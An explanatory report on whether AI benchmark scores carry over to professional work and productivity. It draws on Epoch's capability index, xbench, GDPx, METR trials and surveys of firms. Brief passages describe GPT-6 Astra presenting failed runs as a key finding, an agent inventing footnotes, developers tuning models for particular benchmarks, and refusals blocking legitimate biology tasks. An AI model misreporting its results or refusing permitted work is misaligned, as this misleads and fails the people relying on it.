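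Since 4 November 2026, the index has used a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each AI model's ability, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The range matters most for the strongest models, because a model that gets nearly everything right could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, says that most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's internal version were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made that model's score less certain. The summary also says that scores from Anthropic's version aren't comparable with the public ones, because it relies mostly on internal tests that share few results with Epoch's data.

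Combining benchmarks into one index doesn't remove their faults. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can train models to do well on particular tests, which makes the index overestimate those models. A model's position can also shift slightly when Epoch adds other models' results, even if its own scores stay the same.

### Is one ability enough?

The main assumption behind both xbench's formula and Epoch's is that a single ability determines how well an agent does on every item. Under this assumption, agents may differ in how much of this ability they have, but no agent should be unusually good at law and unusually bad at accounting.

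A fair amount of evidence suggests that this is roughly true of general tests. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median was 0.73 overall and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. These figures probably overstate how similarly the benchmarks rank current models because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation.

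Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second factor, much weaker and only borderline significant, separates models that are good at agentic tasks from those good at vision and advanced maths. The tests most strongly associated with this second factor include OSWorld and TheAgentCompany, which are closer to office work than most of the other tests. Several Claude models scored high on it and GPT-5 scored low, perhaps because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding.

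xbench's own results fit the assumption less well. In May 2025, Perplexity's ordinary search product came second of ten in recruitment but eighth of nine in marketing. Grok 3's search product came ninth in recruitment and third in marketing. Across the nine agents that took both tests, the correlation between the rankings was only about 0.3. Nine agents and 50 tasks per test are too few for a precise figure, and chance differences between agents of similar ability would lower it. But the result is a reason to doubt that a single score could describe agents in both professions.

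Even work within one profession may require more than one ability. OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked ninth of ten at naming companies where a headhunter should look, but second at finding people who met a set of constraints. The first task depends more on knowledge of an industry, and the second on persistent searching.

If tasks depend on two separate abilities, a change in the mix of tasks can look like progress. Suppose agent X succeeds on 80% of searches and 40% of tasks that need industry knowledge, while agent Y succeeds on 40% of searches and 80% of the knowledge tasks. In a round with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If 80% of the next round's tasks are searches, X scores 72% and Y scores 48%, although neither agent has changed. Under a model that assumes a single ability, X would appear to have improved relative to Y. This can happen in live tests whenever different firms supply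 the tasks or the firms' business changes.

A separate scale for each field would help. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of its general index for software engineering, maths and cybersecurity. For software and maths, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination from the general index, then re-estimates the models' abilities from the chosen benchmarks alone. Users can also design their own version, so somebody could build one from professional benchmarks, though it would still depend on difficulties that Epoch estimated mostly from general tests.

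### The missing xbench-Index

Chen and colleagues called their proposed measure the xbench-Index and promised to keep reporting ability scores for agent products. HSG doesn't appear to have published such an index for professional tasks. In its description of the method, HSG still describes the scores as planned and cites the same OpenCompass trial as evidence.

The public datasets also fall short of HSG's plan to replace the questions in its two general tests every quarter. On xbench's Hugging Face page, the newest ScienceQA set is from June 2025 and the newest DeepSearch set is from October 2025. The page has no recruitment or marketing data. HSG may have updated private questions since then.

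xbench's team has instead worked on new benchmarks. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) has 104 everyday tasks for general users. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who include members of the xbench team, built $OneMillion-Bench from 400 expert tasks in law, finance, industry, healthcare and natural science. These benchmarks broaden the range of work that xbench's team can test, but they can't show whether agents have become better recruiters since May 2025. For that, the team would have to run new recruitment tasks and include some of the agents or tasks from the first round.

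## Do capability scores carry over to professional tasks?

Grading one model's work on GDPval takes roughly 2,000 hours of experts' time, while a program can mark a coding test at very little cost. If scores on tests marked by programs reliably predicted scores on tests graded by experts, there would be little reason to build separate professional benchmarks. A firm could choose a model for its legal department by taking the top scorer on a general index such as Epoch's, which combines dozens of benchmarks.

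Such a firm wants to know which model will do the work best and whether that model's work will be good enough to use. Capability scores predict the ranking fairly well, at least when the models differ a lot in ability, but they predict poorly whether the work will be acceptable.

### How high would the correlation have to be?

The median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks' rankings comes mostly from general tests, so it doesn't show how well those tests predict professional work. But it gives a sense of what a correlation of that size would be worth to a buyer. If the scores on two tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the chance that the better of two models on one test is also the better on the other is

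1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

When one agent outscores another on a capability benchmark, the chance that it also does better on professional tasks depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. If the scores are jointly normal, that chance is about 75% with a correlation of 0.7 and about 60% with a correlation of 0.3, which is not much better than guessing.

The correlation also depends on how much the scores of the compared models vary. In October, the leaders on Epoch's index were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The standard deviation of those five scores is only about 1.5 points. Scores vary much more among models released over several years. GPT-5, for example, is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

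Assume that a model's ability in a profession is its general ability plus a separate knack for that profession. If general ability has a standard deviation of σ<sub>g</sub> and the knack has one of σ<sub>k</sub>, the correlation between general and professional ability is

*r* = σ<sub>g</sub> / √(σ<sub>g</sub>² + σ<sub>k</sub>²)

Suppose models' knack for a profession, separate from their general ability, has a standard deviation of 3 points, which is a guess. Across several years of models, whose general ability has a standard deviation of 10, the capability index and professional performance would have a correlation of 0.96. Among the five leaders, the correlation would be 0.45. The index would pick the better of two models 91% of the time across all those years, but only 65% of the time among the leaders, which are the models a buyer is likely to be considering. A reported correlation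 could therefore be accurate and nearly perfect, yet of little help in choosing between the current leaders.

The leading models' rankings on professional tasks only sometimes match their rankings on Epoch's capabilities index. On the Remote Labor Index, Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%) score higher than Fable 5.1 (17.9%), as they do on Epoch's index, although the gap between Opus and Fable is only about eight projects out of 240. On GDP.xlsx, Surge AI's test of professional spreadsheet work, Gemini 4 Argon (38.3%) scores higher than Opus 5.5 (30.3%), although Opus ranks higher on Epoch's index.

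### xbench's first results

xbench's tests of May 2025 are an early case in which good capability scores failed to carry over. All ten products that Chen and colleagues tested had internet search turned on. Scores are out of 100.

| Product | Recruitment overall | Naming companies | Completing histories | Finding people | Marketing overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.5 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 66.2 | 50.8 |
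| Perplexity Search | 64.4 | 88.5 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 34.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.4 | 86.5 | 47.2 | 54.8 | 47.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 61.4 | 71.3 | 50.1 | 62.9 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 84.5 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 45.3 |
| Perplexity Research | 59.1 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3 | 75.0 | 53.1 | 48.6 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.3 | 75.0 | 42.2 | 34.8 | Not reported |
| Grok 3 Search | 47.1 | 82.8 | 45.0 | 13.3 | 46.5 |
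| GPT-4o | 38.9 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 32.0 |

DeepSeek R1 was excellent at maths and code but came eighth of ten in recruitment. It has no marketing score because it couldn't reach sources such as YouTube. Chen and colleagues attribute its low recruitment score to its not being adapted for search. Its results on individual recruitment tasks partly support this explanation. R1 did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro at naming companies where a headhunter should look, which depends heavily on industry knowledge, but was far behind at finding people.

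If so, the result is evidence against using the wrong capability test more than against capability tests in general. A general test of web research, such as HSG's own DeepSearch, might well have predicted R1's trouble. But searching can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 3 was by far the worst at finding people for headhunters but came third at finding influencers for advertisers. Differences in scoring may matter as much as the profession, since only the recruitment judge checks for particular people.

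o3 came first in both professions, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its training and its strong search. They didn't test that explanation, and the two rankings otherwise have little in common. The rank correlation of about 0.3 between them, over nine products, could easily reflect a true value anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. It also depends entirely on the extremes. Without o3, which led both tests, and GPT-4o, which came last in both, the correlation among the other seven products is about −0.4.

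There is a further problem with the published averages, which don't follow from the mix of tasks that Chen and colleagues describe. With the stated shares of 44% for naming companies, 26% for completing histories and 30% for finding people, o3's recruitment average should be

0.44 × 92.3 + 0.26 × 82.8 + 0.30 × 66.2 = 82.0

The published figure is 78.5. Shares of 28%, 30% and 42% reproduce nine of the ten averages almost exactly, so the researchers may have scored a different mix of tasks from the one they describe. Grok 3's average fits neither these shares nor the stated ones. With the stated shares, o3 would still rank first and R1 eighth, but o4-mini-high would drop from joint third to sixth.

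Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published marketing average is 47.6, which no weighting can produce because all three of its category scores are lower: 46.2 on campaigns for online shops, 46.9 on apps and 43.5 on games. Weighting the category scores by their stated shares would put Grok 3 first in marketing with 50.3 and o3 second with 47.8, and the rank correlation between recruitment and marketing would fall to about 0.05. o3's 14-point lead in recruitment is probably real, but its lead in marketing is much less certain.

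### Epoch tries to automate a researcher

Epoch AI runs one of the best-known capability indexes, and its staff have also tested whether the index's top-ranked models can do Epoch's own work. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, made the first attempt in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026). Ho picked three real tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one.

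In one task, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed widely from the real model's, and it lacked a feature for comparing settings. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data. After giving it about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback, Ho still thought it would be better to start from scratch.

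The remaining task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform, which is tedious and takes a person about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy and paste the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, moved the main text to Substack but left out some footnotes and made up the ones it added.

The copying task shows how poorly a headline capability score can carry over to other tasks. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent can complete 50% of the time. Its headline figures come largely from software tasks. Ho reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight, so a horizon of five hours could shrink to as little as three minutes. These shorter horizons have grown at about the same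 rate as the headline figures, doubling roughly twice a year, so the gap reflects agents' current ability more than their rate of improvement.

Profession-aligned scores didn't carry over to Ho's job either. By February, GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval. Ho used other products, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests a benchmark built from professional work can also fail to measure what makes a particular job hard.

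### The Automation Reports

Epoch has since turned this exercise into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. For the October 2026 edition, Hong and colleagues gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks based on Epoch's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model got about as much context as a new hire, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

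The graders marked the output against a rubric of the standards Epoch expects of its employees, where 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, at 65%. No model could reliably meet the standard.

GPT-6 Astra's score is very different from its results on capability tests. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from another is meaningless. But a buyer who saw only the maths and reasoning scores would have had no reason to expect an employer to send back the model's work.

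One of Astra's failures came in a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra limited the models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have noticed the mistake and raised the limit.

Fable 5.1 failed less dramatically at graphic design. It had many examples of Epoch's style, but it made a chart too crowded with information to communicate well. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

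Models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement, such as designing an informative experiment. They could suggest promising research directions but were worse at turning them into experiments that somebody could run. According to Mantell and Stewart, models with publicly available weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Capability tests consist mainly of well-defined problems, which probably explains much of the gap between capability scores and scores on professional tasks.

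Training models for particular benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues also mention, may explain some of the rest. Developers have had little chance to train a model for Epoch's house style.

### What does 65% mean?

Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would reject or send back the models' work on every task if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work at Epoch. The models may also have earned most of their marks on the easier criteria, in which case the missing 35% could take much more than 35% of the effort.

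The models may also have been held to a harsher standard than people are. Ho normally gets many comments on a draft, whereas the models in October had one attempt and no feedback. A new hire's first draft might also fall short of 100%. The average is imprecise too, since it comes from only 11 tasks at a single organisation. If scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average would be about six points.

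Epoch also removes tasks that AI has learned to do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to find what still needs a person, but it makes the average a poor measure of progress. If the chart task had stayed as a twelfth task with full marks, and all tasks counted equally, the leaders would have scored about 68%. If Epoch keeps replacing finished tasks with harder ones, the score could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more of the job.

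Stronger models were available by November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave Epoch's tasks to those two models and four others. The two were at the top of Epoch's capability index, but none of the six met the employee standard.

This is the clearest evidence that a top-ranked model's work can still be unacceptable, because the same organisation ran the index and the work test, and published the result while both models were new. It is not evidence that the index ranks models wrongly, since the best models could all fall short of a standard while the higher-ranked ones still did better work.

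### GDPx's leader and software engineering

The same models lead Epoch's index and the November results on GDPx, SemiAnalysis' benchmark of 11 fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9% and Gemini 4 Neon sixth with 10.1%. When the benchmark came out on 1 November, Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 12%.

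GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 amounts to about six of the 206 tasks, so it could be due to chance. Both models' lead over the Gemini models is more convincing. General capability therefore seems to carry over to GDPx quite well, although GDPx resembles a capability test in how its designers pick tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first overall, but Kan and colleagues call it "bad" at software engineering, one of the most valuable fields in the benchmark. A software company that bought it because of its overall rank could end up with the wrong model.

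The company might have anticipated this from a narrower capability score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses Epoch's separate indexes for maths and software to compare GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, with Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra led the general index by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in maths, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch's later figures for the general index are slightly higher. A three-point gap corresponds to a difference of up to six percentage points on a test like WeirdML and up to 16 on one like ARC-AGI.

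Epoch's software index showed a relative weakness in one version of the model, and GDPx showed one in a later version. These are only two results, but they fit what happened with DeepSeek R1. A capability test probably predicts professional work best when it tests the skill the work depends on most.

However, a model can be weaker than a rival and still be usable. Its rank, high or low, doesn't prove whether its work is acceptable. Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks and concluded that the model was one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". If that is right, a company might be happy with a model that ranks second or third in software.

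Some of the score differences on GDPx are unrelated to skill. Safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous-looking requests, lowered the overall scores of models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, but Kan and colleagues think this is probably because other models refuse more of the tasks. They therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out biology, cybersecurity and alignment and gives partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI leads both rankings.

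Whether a ranking should count refusals depends on what it is for. Someone who wants to know how intelligent a model is should ignore them, but when a filter blocks a biologist's request, the biologist gets no work out of the model, however capable it is. A general capability score can't capture this, because the filters affect some professions far more than others.

### Better models and unfinished work

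Over longer periods, models that do better on capability tests also do better professional work. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, and better scaffolds account for only part of the increase. All three models that the Center for AI Safety added in mid-2026 scored higher than every model it had evaluated before.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores on almost any two benchmarks will appear to rise together when progress is this fast. Among models released at about the same time, the results are mixed.

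*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) offers a description that fits both the progress and the failures. Mollick, a management professor, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which Mollick defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But its abilities are jagged, and it is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The gaps are also harder to describe than they used to be, because they are no longer simple errors and made-up facts.

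Jaggedness, or uneven ability across skills, matters more for finished work than for an average score. A model that is excellent at four parts of a task and poor at the fifth can do very well on capability tests of those four, but the client receives work that includes the poor fifth part. Astra's pilot experiment failed in this way. Astra ran the models but misread why they gave no answers, so the runs were of no use.

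To test properly how well capability scores carry over, researchers would need to run many models of the same generation on both kinds of benchmark, with the same scaffold, and report the correlation. Epoch's six models are too few. Researchers would need about 40 models to show that a measured correlation of 0.7 is reliably above 0.5, and there are probably never 40 frontier models on the market at once.

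## Do professional benchmarks predict productivity?

An agent can do a professional task well without making the firm that uses it any more productive. In the abstract of their xbench paper, Chen and colleagues nevertheless promise metrics that "strongly correlate with productivity value". If that were right, an employer could use a leaderboard to estimate how much more its staff would get done with an agent.

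The benchmark papers don't test whether scores predict productivity, and evidence from workplaces suggests that the link is weak. Technical workers say AI has made their work far more valuable. But in a survey of nearly 6,000 firms, completed in January 2026, 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity.

### What xbench's designers measured

Later in the paper, Chen and colleagues describe the strong correlation as an objective of profession-aligned testing. The market should be able to price an agent's services from its scores, and a higher score should mean a better product. As support, they can cite their use of real cases from headhunters and marketing firms, which is a good reason to think the tasks are relevant. But they collected only the scores, and showing a correlation would also require data on productivity.

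Client acceptance would be the easiest evidence to collect, and xbench's marketing score, which is meant to estimate it, still needs to be checked against it. A marketing firm could mix suggestions from several agents in one list and count how many of each agent's influencers the client hires. Output would be better evidence, and a recruitment firm could measure it by giving its headhunters different agents at random and counting the candidates they place per hour worked. Revenue matters most to the firm's owners, but it also depends on prices, sales staff and the state of the market, so only a very large trial could isolate the agent's contribution.

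Testing whether benchmark scores predict productivity requires many agents. With ten, as in xbench's recruitment benchmark, a measured correlation of 0.7 would be consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. To show that profession-aligned scores predict productivity better than capability scores do, researchers would also have to give the same agents a capability test and compare the two correlations.

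### From a score to a gain in output

If a headhunter starts using an agent that does very well on xbench, the productivity gain depends first on how much of the job the benchmark covers, and xbench leaves out interviews and negotiation. The agent's work must also be good enough for the client.

Somebody has to check the agent's list of candidates, which uses up some of the time saved. For productivity to rise, the headhunter also has to use the agent regularly, and the firm has to put the spare hours to use. If the headhunter finds candidates in a quarter of the time but the firm has no more clients, it makes no more placements per headhunter unless it reorganises the work, for instance by giving each headhunter more searches or employing fewer headhunters.

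Simple arithmetic captures the first of these steps. Let *s* be the share of working time that goes on tasks the agent speeds up, and *k* the speed-up on those tasks. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − *s* hours for the unaffected part and *s*/*k* for the rest, so output per hour is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If the agent quadruples the speed of work that takes up half the headhunter's time, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6 times its old level. Even if the agent made that work instant, output could at most double, because the other half would still take as long as before.

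| Share of time affected | Twice as fast | Four times | Ten times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

An agent that does 10% of a job ten times faster raises output less than one that does 25% of it twice as fast. In Mercor's study, an agent far outperformed junior accountants on four simplified tasks, but the benefit to an accounting firm would depend on how many hours its staff spend on such tasks.

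Any estimate of how much a model speeds up work has to include the time spent checking and repairing its output. Counting that time reduces GPT-5's speed on GDPval from 90 times that of experts to 1.12 times. If GDPval's tasks took up half of a worker's time, the first speed-up would raise the worker's output by 98% and the second would raise it by 6%.

Partial adoption shrinks the gain further. If three in ten of a firm's headhunters use the agent and each becomes 1.6 times as productive, average productivity rises by 18%, not 60%. A benchmark score mainly helps an employer estimate the speed-up and the quality of the work, so the other numbers, such as the adoption rate, have to come from elsewhere.

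### When people change what they do

The limit of two assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) gives an example in which the mix changes. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer uses the time saved to write eight instead of four.

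The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%, as in the table above. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which looks like a gain of 50%. If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. METR's formula for value, the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, gives a gain of 41%.

These measures differ more as the speed-up grows. If AI makes pull requests five times as fast, the three figures become 67%, 124% and 200%. A worker who says AI has tripled their speed may therefore be right about the work they do now, even though the value of that work has risen much less. METR calls a task that somebody does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". An example might be an interactive dashboard for data that a researcher could have read in a spreadsheet.

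Professional benchmarks take their tasks mostly from jobs as they were before agents, so in principle they resemble METR's old tasks. An estimate based on them could be too low because it leaves out the option of doing more of the tasks that agents speed up, but other errors can outweigh this. METR discusses Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who estimated that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They estimated that people regularly use it for 11% of O\*NET tasks, weighted by wages, and that it makes those tasks five times as fast. With a fixed mix of tasks, the same two numbers give only about 10%.

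METR suspects that 17% is too high, because the fivefold speed-up comes from requests that people chose to bring to Claude. A secretary may write one kind of memo in a fifth of the time, but the O\*NET task also covers invoices, reports and financial statements. Benchmarks can mislead in the same way if the items that represent a duty are the ones best suited to an agent.

In a METR note that others at the organisation disagree with, Kwa (2026) applies this reasoning to Anthropic. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could have used at most twice as much code, even if coding became instant. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that they found uses for much more code.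 A standard economic formula that allows for this implies that each researcher's output was multiplied by √8, or about 2.83.

Kwa settles on about 2.5, partly because AI speeds up routine code more than important code. This estimate depends heavily on whether the new code is as good as the old. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a rough figure from a small METR study, the estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Research also depends on computing power, so by one formula that Kwa cites, making researchers 2.83 times as productive would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.77.

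### Delegation or automation?

In February 2026 Brand and Burnham considered what it would mean if agents got near-perfect scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. Because the tasks are self-contained, they expected that professionals would delegate much more, as programmers already do, but would keep their jobs. Agents would speed up the execution of tasks, and people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

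The arithmetic supports the claim about people's time. When half of a job becomes four times as fast, the untouched half grows from 50% to 80% of the working day. Brand and Burnham are also right that a perfect score on one part of a job doesn't show how well an agent would do the rest. Their argument requires only that these three benchmarks don't test the rest, not that agents are bad at it.

But delegation can still lead to job losses. If each worker produces 1.6 times as much and the firm sells no more than before, it needs 37.5% fewer workers, even though no agent can do anyone's whole job. Whether it dismisses them depends on whether lower costs bring in more customers, which no benchmark measures.

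The argument is weakest for people who sell self-contained tasks for a living. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Teutloff and colleagues (2025), who estimate that ChatGPT cut demand for freelance writing and translation by 20–50%, while demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. A freelance translator may have little work left once clients can delegate the translation to AI. The line between a task and a job also depends partly on how managers divide up the work, and companies could reorganise salaried work into self-contained tasks because agents handle those well.

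### Trials with software developers

METR has run two of the most relevant experiments. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks were on the developers' own projects, so they resembled the repairs in SWE-bench. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

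The result is a strong reason not to infer productivity from a model's ability to write code, but it is old. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

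METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the study missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some of their tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Participants who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

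This problem gets worse as agents improve. A trial needs people who will work without AI, and they become scarcer and more expensive to hire as giving up AI means doing more work by hand. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments or a return to fixed tasks.

Neither trial can settle whether benchmark scores predict productivity, because METR compared work with AI to work without it, rather than stronger agents to weaker ones. The trials do suggest that developers benefited more from the tools of late 2025 than from those of early 2025, as rising scores would predict.

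### What workers say

Surveys are cheaper than trials and give much larger estimates of productivity gains. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3 times. One would expect speed to increase more than value if people use AI for many things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

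There are good reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own employees, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked at seven people whose answers to at least two questions implied a tenfold gain or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI, though the two groups were mostly different people doing different work.

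Records of actual use have the same problem. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated from seven technical staff members' sessions that Claude Code sped up the assisted tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analyst considers these figures a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

### Progress at an AI company

If agents raise productivity anywhere, AI companies are a likely place to see it. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse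 the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

These figures come closer to measuring output than workers' opinions do. But the output is a set of benchmark scores, so the study can't independently show that scores reflect anything of value outside the test. Outsiders also can't fully check the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

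### What firms report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks and a university to put the same questions to senior executives of ordinary firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, 69% of firms used some form of AI, and 41% used language models to generate text. Yet 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29%.

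Firms that don't use AI lower that average only slightly. If all the gains came from the 69% of firms that use it, the average among users would be about 0.42%, and roughly 84% of users would still have noticed no effect.

Yotzov and colleagues verified the executives' identities in the American survey, and executives' answers about sales and employment track national statistics well. AI's contribution to sales is much harder to measure. Executives chose among five options. The smallest gain they could choose was "less than 5%", and some with a gain of half a per cent probably chose "no impact". The researchers counted every small gain as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%, so the 0.29% is a rough estimate.

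The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years (about 2.3% in the United States) and to reduce employment by 0.7%. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, found little sign that AI would reduce total employment soon. It did find that routine clerical jobs were declining and that relative demand for skilled technical staff was growing.

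### Official statistics

US productivity growth can look more impressive over a single quarter than over a full year. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the full year to that quarter, so the three earlier quarters must have averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%.

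Productivity statistics don't separate AI from other causes. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so some of the growth came before capable agents existed. The effect that executives report is also too small to show up in these statistics. They report a gain of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year, while the quarterly growth rate can easily move by two points. Even the 2.3% that American executives expect comes to less than 0.8 points a year.

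Task-based forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Among the economists whose forecasts Yotzov and colleagues review, Acemoglu (2025) expects AI to add at most 0.66% to US productivity over ten years, while Briggs and Kodnani (2023) expect it to add 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16% over a decade. The two forecasts measure productivity differently, but that explains little of the gap.

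### Why are the measured gains so small?

Benchmarks may exaggerate what agents can do at work, which would explain why scores are high but productivity gains are small. If so, even people who use AI heavily should gain little from it. METR's first trial fits this explanation, as does the finding in Epoch's Automation Reports that no model met the standard for an employee. METR's second trial fits it less well. Many developers also refused to work without AI tools for $50 an hour, which would be odd if the tools didn't help them.

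Slow adoption explains more. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and American employees for about 1.8. Use is growing quickly, rising among British executives from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year. But low use can't fully explain the small gains. If AI doubled people's speed during those 1.8 hours, they would get 4.5% more done in a 40-hour week. A gain of only 0.29% would mean that AI sped up their work by about 6% during those hours.

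Some of that difference probably comes from gains too small for an executive to notice. The rest may be time that employees saved but then spent checking the output, polishing work that was already good enough or waiting for approval, so it never led to more sales. In that case, the parts of the job that the agent doesn't do could be holding output back even if the benchmark is accurate and staff use the agent.

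Lags in official statistics are a less convincing explanation for the results up to January 2026. If statisticians were slow to detect a boom, executives should have noticed it in their own firms first, and most hadn't. Statistics can still miss benefits such as a better report at the same price, but a survey about sales per employee would miss those too.

None of this rules out large gains later in 2026, since much stronger agents were released after the survey ended. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the survey twice a year. If adoption is the main obstacle, productivity should grow faster at the firms that use agents most than at similar firms that don't. In Britain, firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were already more likely to use AI, but more productive firms also tend to adopt new technology sooner, so the growth may have had other causes.

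## When is a capability test the better choice?

Many people use benchmarks for purposes other than predicting productivity. A researcher may want to know why an agent failed, and a government may want to know whether an agent could help someone make a weapon. Capability tests usually suit both purposes better than profession-aligned benchmarks, because neither question depends on what an employer would pay.

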